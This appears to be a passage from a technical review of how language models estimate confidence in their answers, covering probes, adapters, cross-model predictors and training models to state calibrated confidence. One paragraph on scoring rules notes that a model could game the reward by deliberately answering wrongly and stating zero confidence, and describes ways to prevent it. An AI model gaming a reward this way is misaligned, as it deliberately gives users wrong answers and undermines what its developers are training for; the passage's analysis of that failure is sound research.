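There is also a theoretical reason to expect adapted features to do worse on unfamiliar questions. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares training only a model's linear head with training both the head and the feature extractor.

Suppose, for example, that an input has two parts, u₁ and u₂, and the true output is 2(u₁ + u₂). The model computes a single feature, b₁u₁ + b₂u₂, and multiplies it by a head weight c. Pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the model only needs c = 2. But u₂ is 0 in all the training examples.

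If e is the prediction minus the true output, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = 2e\,(b_1u_1 + b_2u_2), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_1} = 2e\,c\,u_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_2} = 2e\,c\,u_2 = 0$$

Training can change c and b₁ but never b₂. If the head starts at c = 0 and the steps are very small, b₁² − c² stays at its starting value of 1. Training stops when c × b₁ = 2, at about c = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60.

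| Method | c | b₁ | b₂ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train only the head | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Train everything, head starts at 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Train the head first, then everything | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three methods are correct on inputs like the training data. Training everything at once fails on the unfamiliar input (0, 1), where the true output is also 2, because training changed the feature for one kind of input but not the other. Training the head first avoids this problem because the error is already zero when the feature becomes trainable, so there is no gradient to change it.

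Kumar and colleagues proved that this happens more generally in linear models. If the pretrained features are good enough and the new inputs lie partly outside the span of the training inputs, training the whole model gives a much larger error on the new inputs than training a linear probe. This holds at every point during training, so stopping early doesn't help. But if the pretrained features are imperfect, training the whole model gives a better fit on inputs like the training data.

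They found the same trade-off in image classifiers. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on images of black bears and sloth bears and tested it on images of brown bears and polar bears.

| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train everything | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe first, then train everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

*Average accuracy in percent, over six familiar and ten unfamiliar test sets.*

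The linear probe beat full training on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets. The other two were designed to resemble the training data closely. Full training could also do better on unfamiliar images when the pretrained features were worse. Starting full training from a fitted probe matched or beat both the probe alone and ordinary full training on all ten sets.

### Do confidence estimates show the same distortion?

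Most of the results don't fit the theory's prediction that a frozen probe should have the advantage when the questions change. In Kapoor and colleagues' transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, the probe did badly and the prompted adapters still performed well. Obeso and colleagues' adapters also kept most of their advantage on medical questions. The results that fit best are the larger Llama model's reduced gain on maths and the transfer to maths in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, where the frozen probe did better, although neither method was useful.

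The simplest explanation is that the frozen features don't meet the main condition of Kumar and colleagues' theory, which is that one linear head works for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues found that the direction separating correct from incorrect answers differed greatly between datasets. If no single direction works for all of them, preserving the frozen features has much less benefit.

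Adapter training also differs from the training that the theory describes. Kapoor and colleagues penalised changes to the model's predictions, which limits how much the features can change, and trained on 16 datasets, which leaves fewer kinds of question outside the training data. Because they used a correctness prompt, training also did not start with a random head. This is similar to fitting the head first, but it is a weaker remedy because the prompt produces inaccurate judgements before training.

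Low-rank adapters can also disturb features in a way that the theory doesn't describe. Full training leaves the weights unchanged for input directions that never occur in the training data. In LoRA, however, the matrix A starts with random values in every direction, so once B is no longer zero, the product BA changes the output for those directions too, by amounts that the training data doesn't control. It is unclear how much this matters, since 20,000 questions contain far more tokens than an activation has dimensions, and few directions may be entirely unfamiliar.

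The remedy would be easy to try on confidence estimates. A researcher would fit a linear probe, use its weights as the starting head, and only then switch on the adapters. An untrained head initially sends gradients back along arbitrary directions, while a fitted head sends them along a direction already related to correctness and makes them smaller wherever its estimate is good. Fitting the probe adds seconds or minutes to a training run that takes hours. Comparing the two starting points on unfamiliar questions would show whether distortion reduces the adapters' advantage.

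## Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

Researchers usually add confidence adapters to the model that generated the answers. That makes sense if the model contains information about its answers that other models lack. Otherwise, developers could train one predictor and use it for many models, including closed ones whose weights and activations they can't access.

### Private access or a general skill

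Suppose two models both answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but one strongly associates Canberra with Australia and the other was nearly as likely to write "Sydney". Their activations may show which answer was close to a guess. On this view, a model's activations contain information about its uncertainty that its text does not, so a predictor built on that model should estimate confidence in its answers better than one built on any other model.

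The alternative view is that predicting correctness is a general skill. A predictor can do well if it has learned the right answer, or if it has learned which kinds of question models tend to get wrong. Neither requires access to the model that answered. A model may even be at a disadvantage when judging its own answers, because if it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably give that answer and then rate it as correct.

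*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a test: a model with private access should do better than another model that has the same external information. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict its own outputs better just because the two models were trained differently. The test can also miss private access that does exist if the other model is much stronger.

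A partial remedy is to have two models, A and B, each predict both models' correctness. If S(X→Y) is the AUROC of predictor X on target Y, the average advantage of predicting oneself is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[S(A{\to}A) - S(B{\to}A) + S(B{\to}B) - S(A{\to}B)\bigr]$$

If A is the better predictor by the same amount on both targets, that amount raises the first difference and lowers the second, so it cancels out.

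In an early test of this kind, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and trained each to forecast both models' success on TriviaQA.

| Predictor | Predicting model A | Predicting model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

*AUROC.*

Model B was better than model A at predicting B, but the two were equally good at predicting A. The average advantage D is 0.013. Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging, which seems fair. The results suggest that some information is specific to each model, but that most of what a predictor needs is not.

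### One model judging another

Kapoor and colleagues applied prompted adapters trained on one model to another model's answers. Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC on LLaMA 2 7B's answers than LLaMA 2 7B had on its own answers. They concluded that what these estimators learn is probably not specific to one model. But Mistral 7B is the stronger model, so the result shows only that greater ability can outweigh any private information a model has about its own answers.

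Obeso and colleagues trained a detector with adapters on each of five models, using that model's own long answers, and then ran each detector on text from the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. This difference is small but not negligible, since adapters improved on linear probes by about 0.04 on long answers.

Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's text. This may be partly because larger models also have larger adapters. All the detectors did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because such text contains true details that a smaller detector hasn't learned. The source of the training text mattered little. A detector built on Mistral Small 24B did about as well after training on Llama 3.1 8B's answers as after training on Mistral's own, and the results differed by at most 0.02.

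### The test with and without the answer

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive comparison. Models wrote free-form answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model that had the correct answers graded the responses. The predictor reads the question, the name of the model that answered and its response, followed by a correctness prompt. Xiao and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for one pass through about 10,000 graded examples and tested them on about 3,500 others.

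They also trained predictors to forecast, without seeing the response, whether the named model will answer correctly. This reduces the advantage a predictor gets from being able to answer more questions correctly itself.

| Predictor | Target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
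| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

*AUROC.*

When the response was shown, Qwen was far better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scores higher on MMLU. They describe the two models as roughly equal when the response was not shown, and conclude that models have little or no private information about whether their own answers are correct.

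That conclusion rests mainly on accuracy, which is a poor measure here. Llama's forecasts of its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's forecasts of Llama's success were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always forecasting success would be about as accurate. Qwen forecast its own success better than Llama did, by 0.031 in AUROC, a difference that accuracy does not show.

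The average self-advantage D is about 0.01 without the response and −0.02 with it. A smaller pair, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, shows the same pattern (0.009 and −0.014). These values are close to the noise, since Xiao and colleagues report both 0.719 and 0.730 for Qwen2.5 7B forecasting its own success. The pattern is still plausible, because private access could help a model forecast whether it will recall a fact, but a false belief that produced a wrong answer can also lead the model to approve that answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise reports that models prompted to check solutions tended to accept wrong ones from themselves or their own model family.

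Training might also destroy private information, so Xiao and colleagues had five untrained models judge themselves and one another. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models judged themselves and 0.694 when they judged another model. Qwen3 8B judged each of the other four models better than that model judged itself, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 compared with 0.59 to 0.72.

### Questions on which models disagree

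In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for private access. They argue that ordinary tests hide it because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of models they tested were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. So if an outside model's activations show that it will probably fail, they also predict the target's failure.

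Ashuach and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the target's own activations at the last token of the question, and others used another model's. The researchers then scored the probes separately on disputed questions, where only one of the two models was right.

| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disputed | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disputed | MATH, all | MATH, disputed |
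|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.031 | +0.081 | +0.024 | +0.035 | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | +0.030 | −0.012 | +0.042 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | +0.039 | 0.000 | +0.031 | +0.004 | +0.011 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.001 | +0.012 | −0.003 | +0.045 | −0.016 | +0.001 |

*AUROC of the probe on the target's own activations minus that of the best probe on another model's, using the best layers. HotpotQA contains factual questions that combine several facts.*

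Across all questions, only Gemma's own activations gave a reliable advantage, and they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models. On disputed factual questions, every model's own activations did better, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight cases above. Results were weaker on a third factual dataset, and there was no advantage on maths.

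A plausible explanation is that the facts a model can recall depend on its training, while the difficulty of a maths problem can be judged from its text. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable from about 25% to 40% of the way through the probed layers, where models seem to retrieve stored facts.

The private signal is weak, however. Ashuach and colleagues also report what share of the gap to a perfect score each gain closes. From those shares, the AUROC of the models' own probes on disputed TriviaQA questions works out to only about 0.53 to 0.61.

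The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. On a disputed question, the outside model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so any information in the outside model's activations about its own success pushes the estimate in the wrong direction. This probably exaggerates the gap. It doesn't explain the gap away, because the private-access view predicts that a model's activations contain information about its own success.

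Research is also divided on whether models can predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their correctness. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about each other's behaviour and found no advantage for self-prediction. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, but Claude Sonnet 4 predicted it better from the same record.

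Any private signal also seems to have little effect on models' self-reports. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how often they said yes. A model's forecasts matched another model's performance about as well as its own. This is compatible with Ashuach and colleagues' result, because a weak signal in the activations need not affect the model's reply.

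### What equal scores leave open

Suppose one predictor uses the target model's activations and another uses an outside model's knowledge, and each has an AUROC of 0.80. Averaging their scores raises the AUROC to 0.88 if both scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, but leaves it at 0.80 if both predictors use the same evidence.

Kapoor et al., Obeso et al. and Xiao et al. compared predictors one at a time, which can't show whether a model's own activations contain information that outside predictors lack. A better test would be to fit a small classifier to both the score from the model's activations and the score from an outside predictor. If this combination beat the outside predictor alone, and also beat a combination of two outside predictors of similar quality, the model's activations would probably be adding such information.

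Sharing the target's weights also differs from reading its activations. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the self-predictor starts from the target's weights but processes the question inside a new prompt and with adapters that change the features. Ashuach and colleagues' probes read activations from the unmodified model. Those activations could contain a private signal that the new prompt or adapters remove, so the studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

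Some signals that seem internal to a model can also be read from its text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a small model that runs its layers several times per token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right, but a fine-tuned language model that read the same tokens did about as well. The study covers one model family and mostly synthetic logic questions, so it only weakly supports the general-skill view.

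### One predictor for eight models

If skill at judging answers is mostly general, training on several models' answers should improve it. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared it with predictors that also started from Qwen3 8B but were each trained on one target model's answers.

| Target | AUROC, one model's answers | AUROC, eight models' answers | ECE, one | ECE, eight |
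|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.035 | 0.021 |

AUROC improved for all eight targets, by 0.041 on average, while calibration was already good and changed little. The last row is especially relevant to the debate because its target and predictor are the same model, Qwen3 8B. Training with seven other models' answers helped it judge its own answers better than training on its own answers alone.

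Part of the gain comes from longer training. The shared predictor saw eight times as many graded answers to the same questions. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor until they began to overfit, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.894 with one model's answers and 0.912 with eight models' answers, which narrowed the gap from 0.033 to 0.018. It is still unclear whether the rest of the gain comes from the variety of models or just from more graded answers, since the single-model predictor never saw more than about 10,000.

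The shared predictor also worked on two models absent from its training data. On Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own answers. On Qwen3 32B, the two were nearly equal, at 0.877 for the shared predictor and 0.876 for the model's own.

### Question, answer and phrasing

To find out what the predictors use, Xiao and colleagues retrained them on Llama 3.1 8B's answers with parts of the input removed.

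| Input | One model's answers | Eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question, chosen option and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

*AUROC.*

The question alone accounts for about two thirds of the single-model predictor's performance above chance. Training on other models helps here too, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

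Adding the chosen option raises AUROC by 0.07 to 0.08, presumably because the predictor can now compare the option with its own knowledge. Adding the full response raises it by another 0.04 to 0.05. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the responses average about 200 tokens and often include working for maths questions, so some of the gain may come from the predictor checking the reasoning.

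The identity of the answering model matters less. When Xiao and colleagues removed the model's name from the version that receives only the question and chosen option, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the 0.810 of the single-model version. The shared predictor therefore probably relies mostly on its own knowledge and on difficulties that models share.

### Moving to new questions

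The shared predictor transfers less well to a new dataset than to a new model. Xiao and colleagues trained it on MMLU and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA.

| Predictor | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained prompt | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Trained on Llama's TriviaQA answers | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on eight models' MMLU answers | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.896 | 0.031 |

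The ranking transferred almost perfectly, but the probabilities did not. Xiao and colleagues recalibrated them by fitting a smooth curve from the predictor's score to the actual share of correct answers, using 5% of the TriviaQA data (roughly 700 graded answers). This lowered the ECE from 0.105 to 0.031 without retraining the model.

### Scoring closed models

An outside predictor needs only the question and the answer, so it can score answers from closed models. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) applied this idea before these trained predictors existed. It used Llama 2's token probabilities as confidence estimates for other models' answers, and they ranked the answers better than those models' own stated confidence. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a second model's token probabilities to check the actions of closed agents. Neither method requires training, but training on graded answers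 should improve the estimates.

The main drawback is having to run a second model. Xiao and colleagues measured about an eighth of a second per MMLU example for their 8-billion-parameter predictor. Running it adds little to the computation a large closed model uses to answer, but it adds a considerable amount for a small open model, where a frozen probe adds almost none.

The harder problem is that the best closed models contain much more knowledge than a small predictor. Xiao and colleagues tested only open-weight targets, and among the Qwen2.5 models the shared predictor's AUROC fell from 0.894 on the 3B version to 0.840 on the 72B version. Obeso and colleagues saw the same decline with larger targets. Owners of closed models can also hide the models' reasoning, which removes text the predictor could otherwise use, and can update the models without notice. A developer would therefore need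 to grade a sample of the closed model's answers before relying on the predictor's scores, and grade a new sample after each update.

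## Training a model to state what a probe finds

Most users see only a model's text, so they can't use a probe and have to rely on the model's stated confidence, which is usually much less accurate. A developer with access to the activations can use a probe once to produce training targets, then train the model to state the probe's estimate when users ask for it.

### From a probe's score to a stated number

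The developer first fits a probe to the frozen model's graded answers. The model then answers a new set of questions, stating its confidence each time, and the probe scores every answer. Suppose the model writes "Sydney, 95" and the probe gives that answer a probability of 0.31. The developer changes the text to "Sydney, 31" and fine-tunes the model on it, usually through low-rank adapters. For the tokens of the new number s, the loss is

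$$L = -\ln P(s \mid q, a)$$

where q is the question and a is the answer. The answer stays wrong in the training text, because the aim is to change only the number that follows it. *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences* (2024) used an early version of this procedure, with recalibrated uncertainty estimates as targets.

### Training on right-or-wrong labels

The developer can also skip the probe and reward the model according to whether its answer was correct. This requires a proper scoring rule, which is a reward whose expected value is highest when the model states the true probability. The logarithmic rule pays ln p̂ for a correct answer and ln(1 − p̂) for a wrong one, where p̂ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward and its derivative are

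$$f(\hat p) = p \ln \hat p + (1-p)\ln(1-\hat p), \qquad f'(\hat p) = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

The derivative is zero only at p̂ = p, and the second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is the maximum. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct, stating 0.7 earns −0.611 on average, compared with −0.693 for stating 0.5 and −0.765 for stating 0.9. A simpler reward of p̂ for a correct answer and 1 − p̂ for a wrong one would not work, because its expected value here is 0.3 + 0.4p̂, which the model would maximize by always claiming certainty.

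A scoring rule can also reward bad answers, because a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 gets the best possible score. The developer can prevent this by keeping the answers fixed while training the confidence, or by adding a reward for correctness. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, adds such a reward. Its total reward is z − (p̂ − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p̂ is the stated confidence. If the model states the true probability p that its answer is correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward.

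Training a model to copy a probe's numbers doesn't guarantee that the model will be calibrated, as Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewarding Doubt*. Suppose the probe gives some questions 0.3 and an equal number 0.9, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. The loss is lowest when the model writes "30" half the time and "90" half the time. About 60% of its answers are correct whichever number it writes, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.3 even though every target was accurate. A proper scoring rule would train it to write "60". Averaging the numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each, also yields 60, but this requires token probabilities or repeated sampling.

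### Reasoning models taught by their own probes

Xi and colleagues tested the hybrid on Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times, and a linear probe scored the answers. The researchers replaced the confidence numbers in the reasoning as well as the final one. A "definitely" in the reasoning could then contradict a confidence of 35, so another language model checked each response for consistency. Xi and colleagues trained on 10,000 responses, at most one per question. They started from each model's base version, before instruction or reasoning training, and updated all the weights instead of using adapters.

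They compared several kinds of target, including the share of the 20 answers to a question that were correct and the probe's average over all 20. They also tested *ConfTuner* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which uses no probe and trains the final number on correctness labels with a version of the Brier score.

| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
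|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's statement | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Trained on share of correct samples | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained with *ConfTuner* | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on probe's score per answer | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on probe's average per question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Frozen probe on the original model | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

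*Results for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns average three factual sets that were not used in training.*

Training on the probe's scores removed most of the calibration error, and the improvement carried over to the other factual sets. Ministral's ECE on those sets fell from 0.634 to 0.140 when it was trained on a score for each answer, and to 0.089 when it was trained on the average score for each question. Nearly all of the improvement came from the training targets. When Xi and colleagues trained Qwen on the same kind of responses but kept the original confidence numbers, its ECE on the other sets was still 0.522.

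The comparison with *ConfTuner* is much closer. On unfamiliar questions, *ConfTuner* had slightly higher calibration error than either probe-trained version, but it ranked answers better and had a lower Brier score (0.136, against 0.147 and 0.141). The *ConfTuner* figures come from one run, while the others average three. These results give little reason to think that training on a probe's scores works better than training on correctness labels. The probe-trained model's clearest advantage was consistency between the confidence stated in its reasoning and its final number. Among responses that stated both, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases with *ConfTuner* and 0.1% with Probe-SD, the version trained on per-answer scores.

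### Why the more accurate target taught less

The share of correct samples estimates a model's accuracy on a question better than the probe's average does. For Qwen, the root-mean-square error was 0.077 with ten samples, compared with 0.187 for the probe. But the model trained on the share of correct samples had about twice the calibration error on unfamiliar questions as the model trained on the probe's average.

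Xi and colleagues swapped the values of the sampled-accuracy and probe targets while keeping the order of each. Giving the sampled-accuracy targets the probe's less extreme values halved the ECE on TriviaQA, from 0.096 to 0.047, but left it about the same on the other datasets. Using the probe's order with the sampled-accuracy values lowered the ECE on the other datasets from 0.228 to 0.145. The order of the targets therefore mattered most for new kinds of question.

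Their explanation is that the probe's score depends only on information in the model's activations, which the trained model can also learn to use. Sampled accuracy also reflects differences between questions that the activations don't encode, and the model can only memorise those. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Most of the gain came from questions that the models almost never answered correctly, where training on sampled accuracy left their confidence too high.

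The scatter in the "30 or 90" example probably contributes too. In a separate experiment on MMLU, the standard deviation of confidence across repeated runs of the same prompt was 0.198 for the model trained on sampled accuracy and 0.088 for the probe-taught model.

Training on the probe's scores doesn't correct firm misconceptions. On MMLU questions where Qwen chose the same wrong answer in all four orderings of the options, the original model stated 89% confidence on average. The probe gave 67% and the probe-taught model 69%.

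### From trivia to maths

Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe still ranked answers to maths problems usefully, but it was no longer well calibrated. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.864 and its ECE was 0.398. The original model was right 94% of the time, so if the probe's estimates were too low throughout, they averaged only about 0.55. The probe had learned to scale its estimates on trivia questions, which the model got right about 73% of the time.

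The probe-taught model had a similar AUROC on MATH-500 (0.872) but an ECE of only 0.053. The AUROC shows that the ranking carried over, since the same training without the probe's numbers gave 0.718. The low ECE isn't strong evidence that the model had learned a more general probability scale, because almost any high number looks well calibrated when 94% of answers are correct. The original model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.045 even though its AUROC was only 0.638. Xi and colleagues claim calibration only for questions about facts.

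### A pre-registered failure

Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested a related method on Gemma 3 4B, and the method failed under the preregistered plan. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the title, the targets depend on correctness and not just on agreement among the samples.

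The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with targets close to 95%. Because the adapters were trained on almost no examples of low confidence, the model learned to state 95% regardless of the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change that was not in the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with randomly shuffled targets scored 0.501. But the model almost always stated one of two confidence levels. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22% were correct, and 95% for 498, of which 77% were correct, so the ECE was about 0.18. Replacing the two values with 22% and 77% would remove nearly all of that error on these questions, but would still leave only two levels of confidence.

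The repaired model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Accuracy fell just as far in the original experiment, which excluded false answers from the training data, so those answers probably aren't the main cause. Both runs trained the adapters to reproduce the answers and the confidence numbers, with no penalty for departing from the original model.

### A preprint on eight models

Cacioli's later preprint, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), replaces sampled accuracy with a probe's scores and covers eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in every model except the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, while average stated confidence was between about 95% and 99%.

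After training with adapters, the stated confidence of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probes' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC averaged over repeated runs was 0.836 for an 8B Llama model, 0.801 for a 7B Qwen model and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. At 70 billion parameters, the method needed two stages of training and closed only 66% of the gap. That result was calculated from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, not from the number the model wrote.

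Cacioli attributes the original failure to poor routing of an existing signal, as in the routing studies described earlier. As evidence, Cacioli reports that swapping activations at the position where the model states its confidence changed that confidence but left 83% of answers unchanged. The exact figures need replication because they come from one researcher's preprint, but the main finding agrees with Xi and colleagues' results on different models.

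### Reinforcement learning with the logarithmic rule

Bani-Harouni and colleagues train stated confidence directly with the logarithmic scoring rule. The model answers the question, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning updates the adapters using only the reward for that number. The answer is already fixed by then, so training doesn't encourage deliberately wrong answers. Training Llama 3 8B this way took seven days on one GPU.

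The researchers cap confidence at 0.999, because a wrong answer at a confidence of 1 would receive an infinite penalty. With this cap, stating 10 instead of 9 raises the model's expected score only if its answer has more than about a 97.8% chance of being correct.

They compared the trained statements with a neural network that reads one layer of the frozen model, based on Azaria and Mitchell's design.

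| Model | Test set | ECE, frozen probe | ECE, trained statement | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, trained statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.817 | 0.859 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.850 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.019 | 0.148 | 0.798 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.099 | 0.130 | 0.874 | 0.893 |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 0.030 | 0.092 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
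| Llama 3 8B | MedQA | 0.210 | 0.115 | 0.551 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.482 | 0.293 | 0.537 | 0.639 |

*All the estimators learned from TriviaQA.*

On TriviaQA, the trained confidence statements usually ranked answers better than the probe did, but the probe was always better calibrated. On the two unfamiliar datasets, the statements were better on both measures, though still poor. On CommonsenseQA, their ECE was no better than the untrained model's 0.282.

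The probe and the trained model used different prompts, so they judged different answers. Accuracy differed most for Qwen2.5 3B, which was right 25% of the time with the probe's prompt and 42% with the trained model's. That makes its large gain in AUROC hard to interpret.

In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that overfitting has made separate estimators look worse than they are in such comparisons. When they limited how long the estimator trained, its AUROC was 0.161 higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence on familiar questions and 0.078 higher on unfamiliar ones. Longer training worsened its Brier score on unfamiliar questions from 0.184 to 0.258. The result favours a separate estimator over stated confidence, but it doesn't show that a frozen probe would also do better, because their estimator is a second copy of the language model with all its weights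 trained.

### Steering instead of retraining

Miao and Ungar changed the stated number without changing any weights. They asked each model for its confidence under 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of certainty. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when confidence was below 25% from the average when it was above 75%. Averaging these differences over questions gave a direction v, which they scaled to the typical size of an activation and added while the model wrote its confidence:

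$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α raises stated confidence and a negative one lowers it. On TriviaQA, moving α from −0.75 to 0.75 raised Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 18% to 88%.

Miao and Ungar measured the confidence that each α produced on validation questions. For each new question, a linear probe estimated the model's chance of success from the activation at the end of the question, and they chose the α that should produce a confidence equal to that estimate. On MATH, this lowered ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral 7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

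The model is asked for its confidence in a separate request from the answer. When a model solves the problem and states its confidence in the same response, the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are negatively aligned, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Steering a joint response also made the answers less accurate.

These figures compare the average of 50 confidence statements for each question with accuracy over 50 separate solutions. The method also has limited practical use, because anyone who can steer the activations can read the probe and display its estimate directly. The experiment is more valuable as evidence that the direction controls stated confidence. Ji, Yu and colleagues similarly found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that one linear feature governs how uncertain a model sounds, and that this feature correlates only moderately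 with how much the model's answers vary in meaning.

### Whether the statement can exceed the probe

Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that the quality of the training targets limits how accurate the learned confidence can be. This is true of systematic errors, such as the high scores a probe gives to firm misconceptions. But errors that vary unpredictably between questions can partly cancel, because the model learns what similar questions have in common. A trained model can therefore do somewhat better than the probe that produced its targets.

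The fairest test is Xi and colleagues' experiment on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice set, because the original and probe-taught models were equally accurate there (80.6%). The probe-taught model had an ECE of 0.058 and an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.089 and 0.828 for the probe. On MMLU, which supplied the training questions, the two had almost the same AUROC. On the factual sets, Qwen's probe remained better than the probe-taught model. Cacioli's preprint reports an AUROC of 0.862 on GSM8K, higher than the probe's, but it again uses token probabilities instead of the written number. A model trained to state its confidence can therefore outperform the probe, but the evidence suggests that the gains are small and depend on the questions.

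The student can also be another probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* fits a probe to activations from after the model has answered, then trains a linear predictor to estimate that probe's output from activations before the answer. The predictor has less information than its teacher, but if the teacher is accurate, the best prediction of its output from the earlier activations is also the best prediction of correctness from them. The teacher's outputs are also less noisy training targets than correctness labels. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, the label is either 0 or 1, while a good teacher gives a value near 0.7. The paper reports that the predictor recovers much of the calibration improvement gained by waiting for the answer.

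### Whether the original probe stays valid

Fine-tuning changes the activations that the original probe reads. If an activation moves from h to h + δ, the probe's log-odds become

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \delta$$

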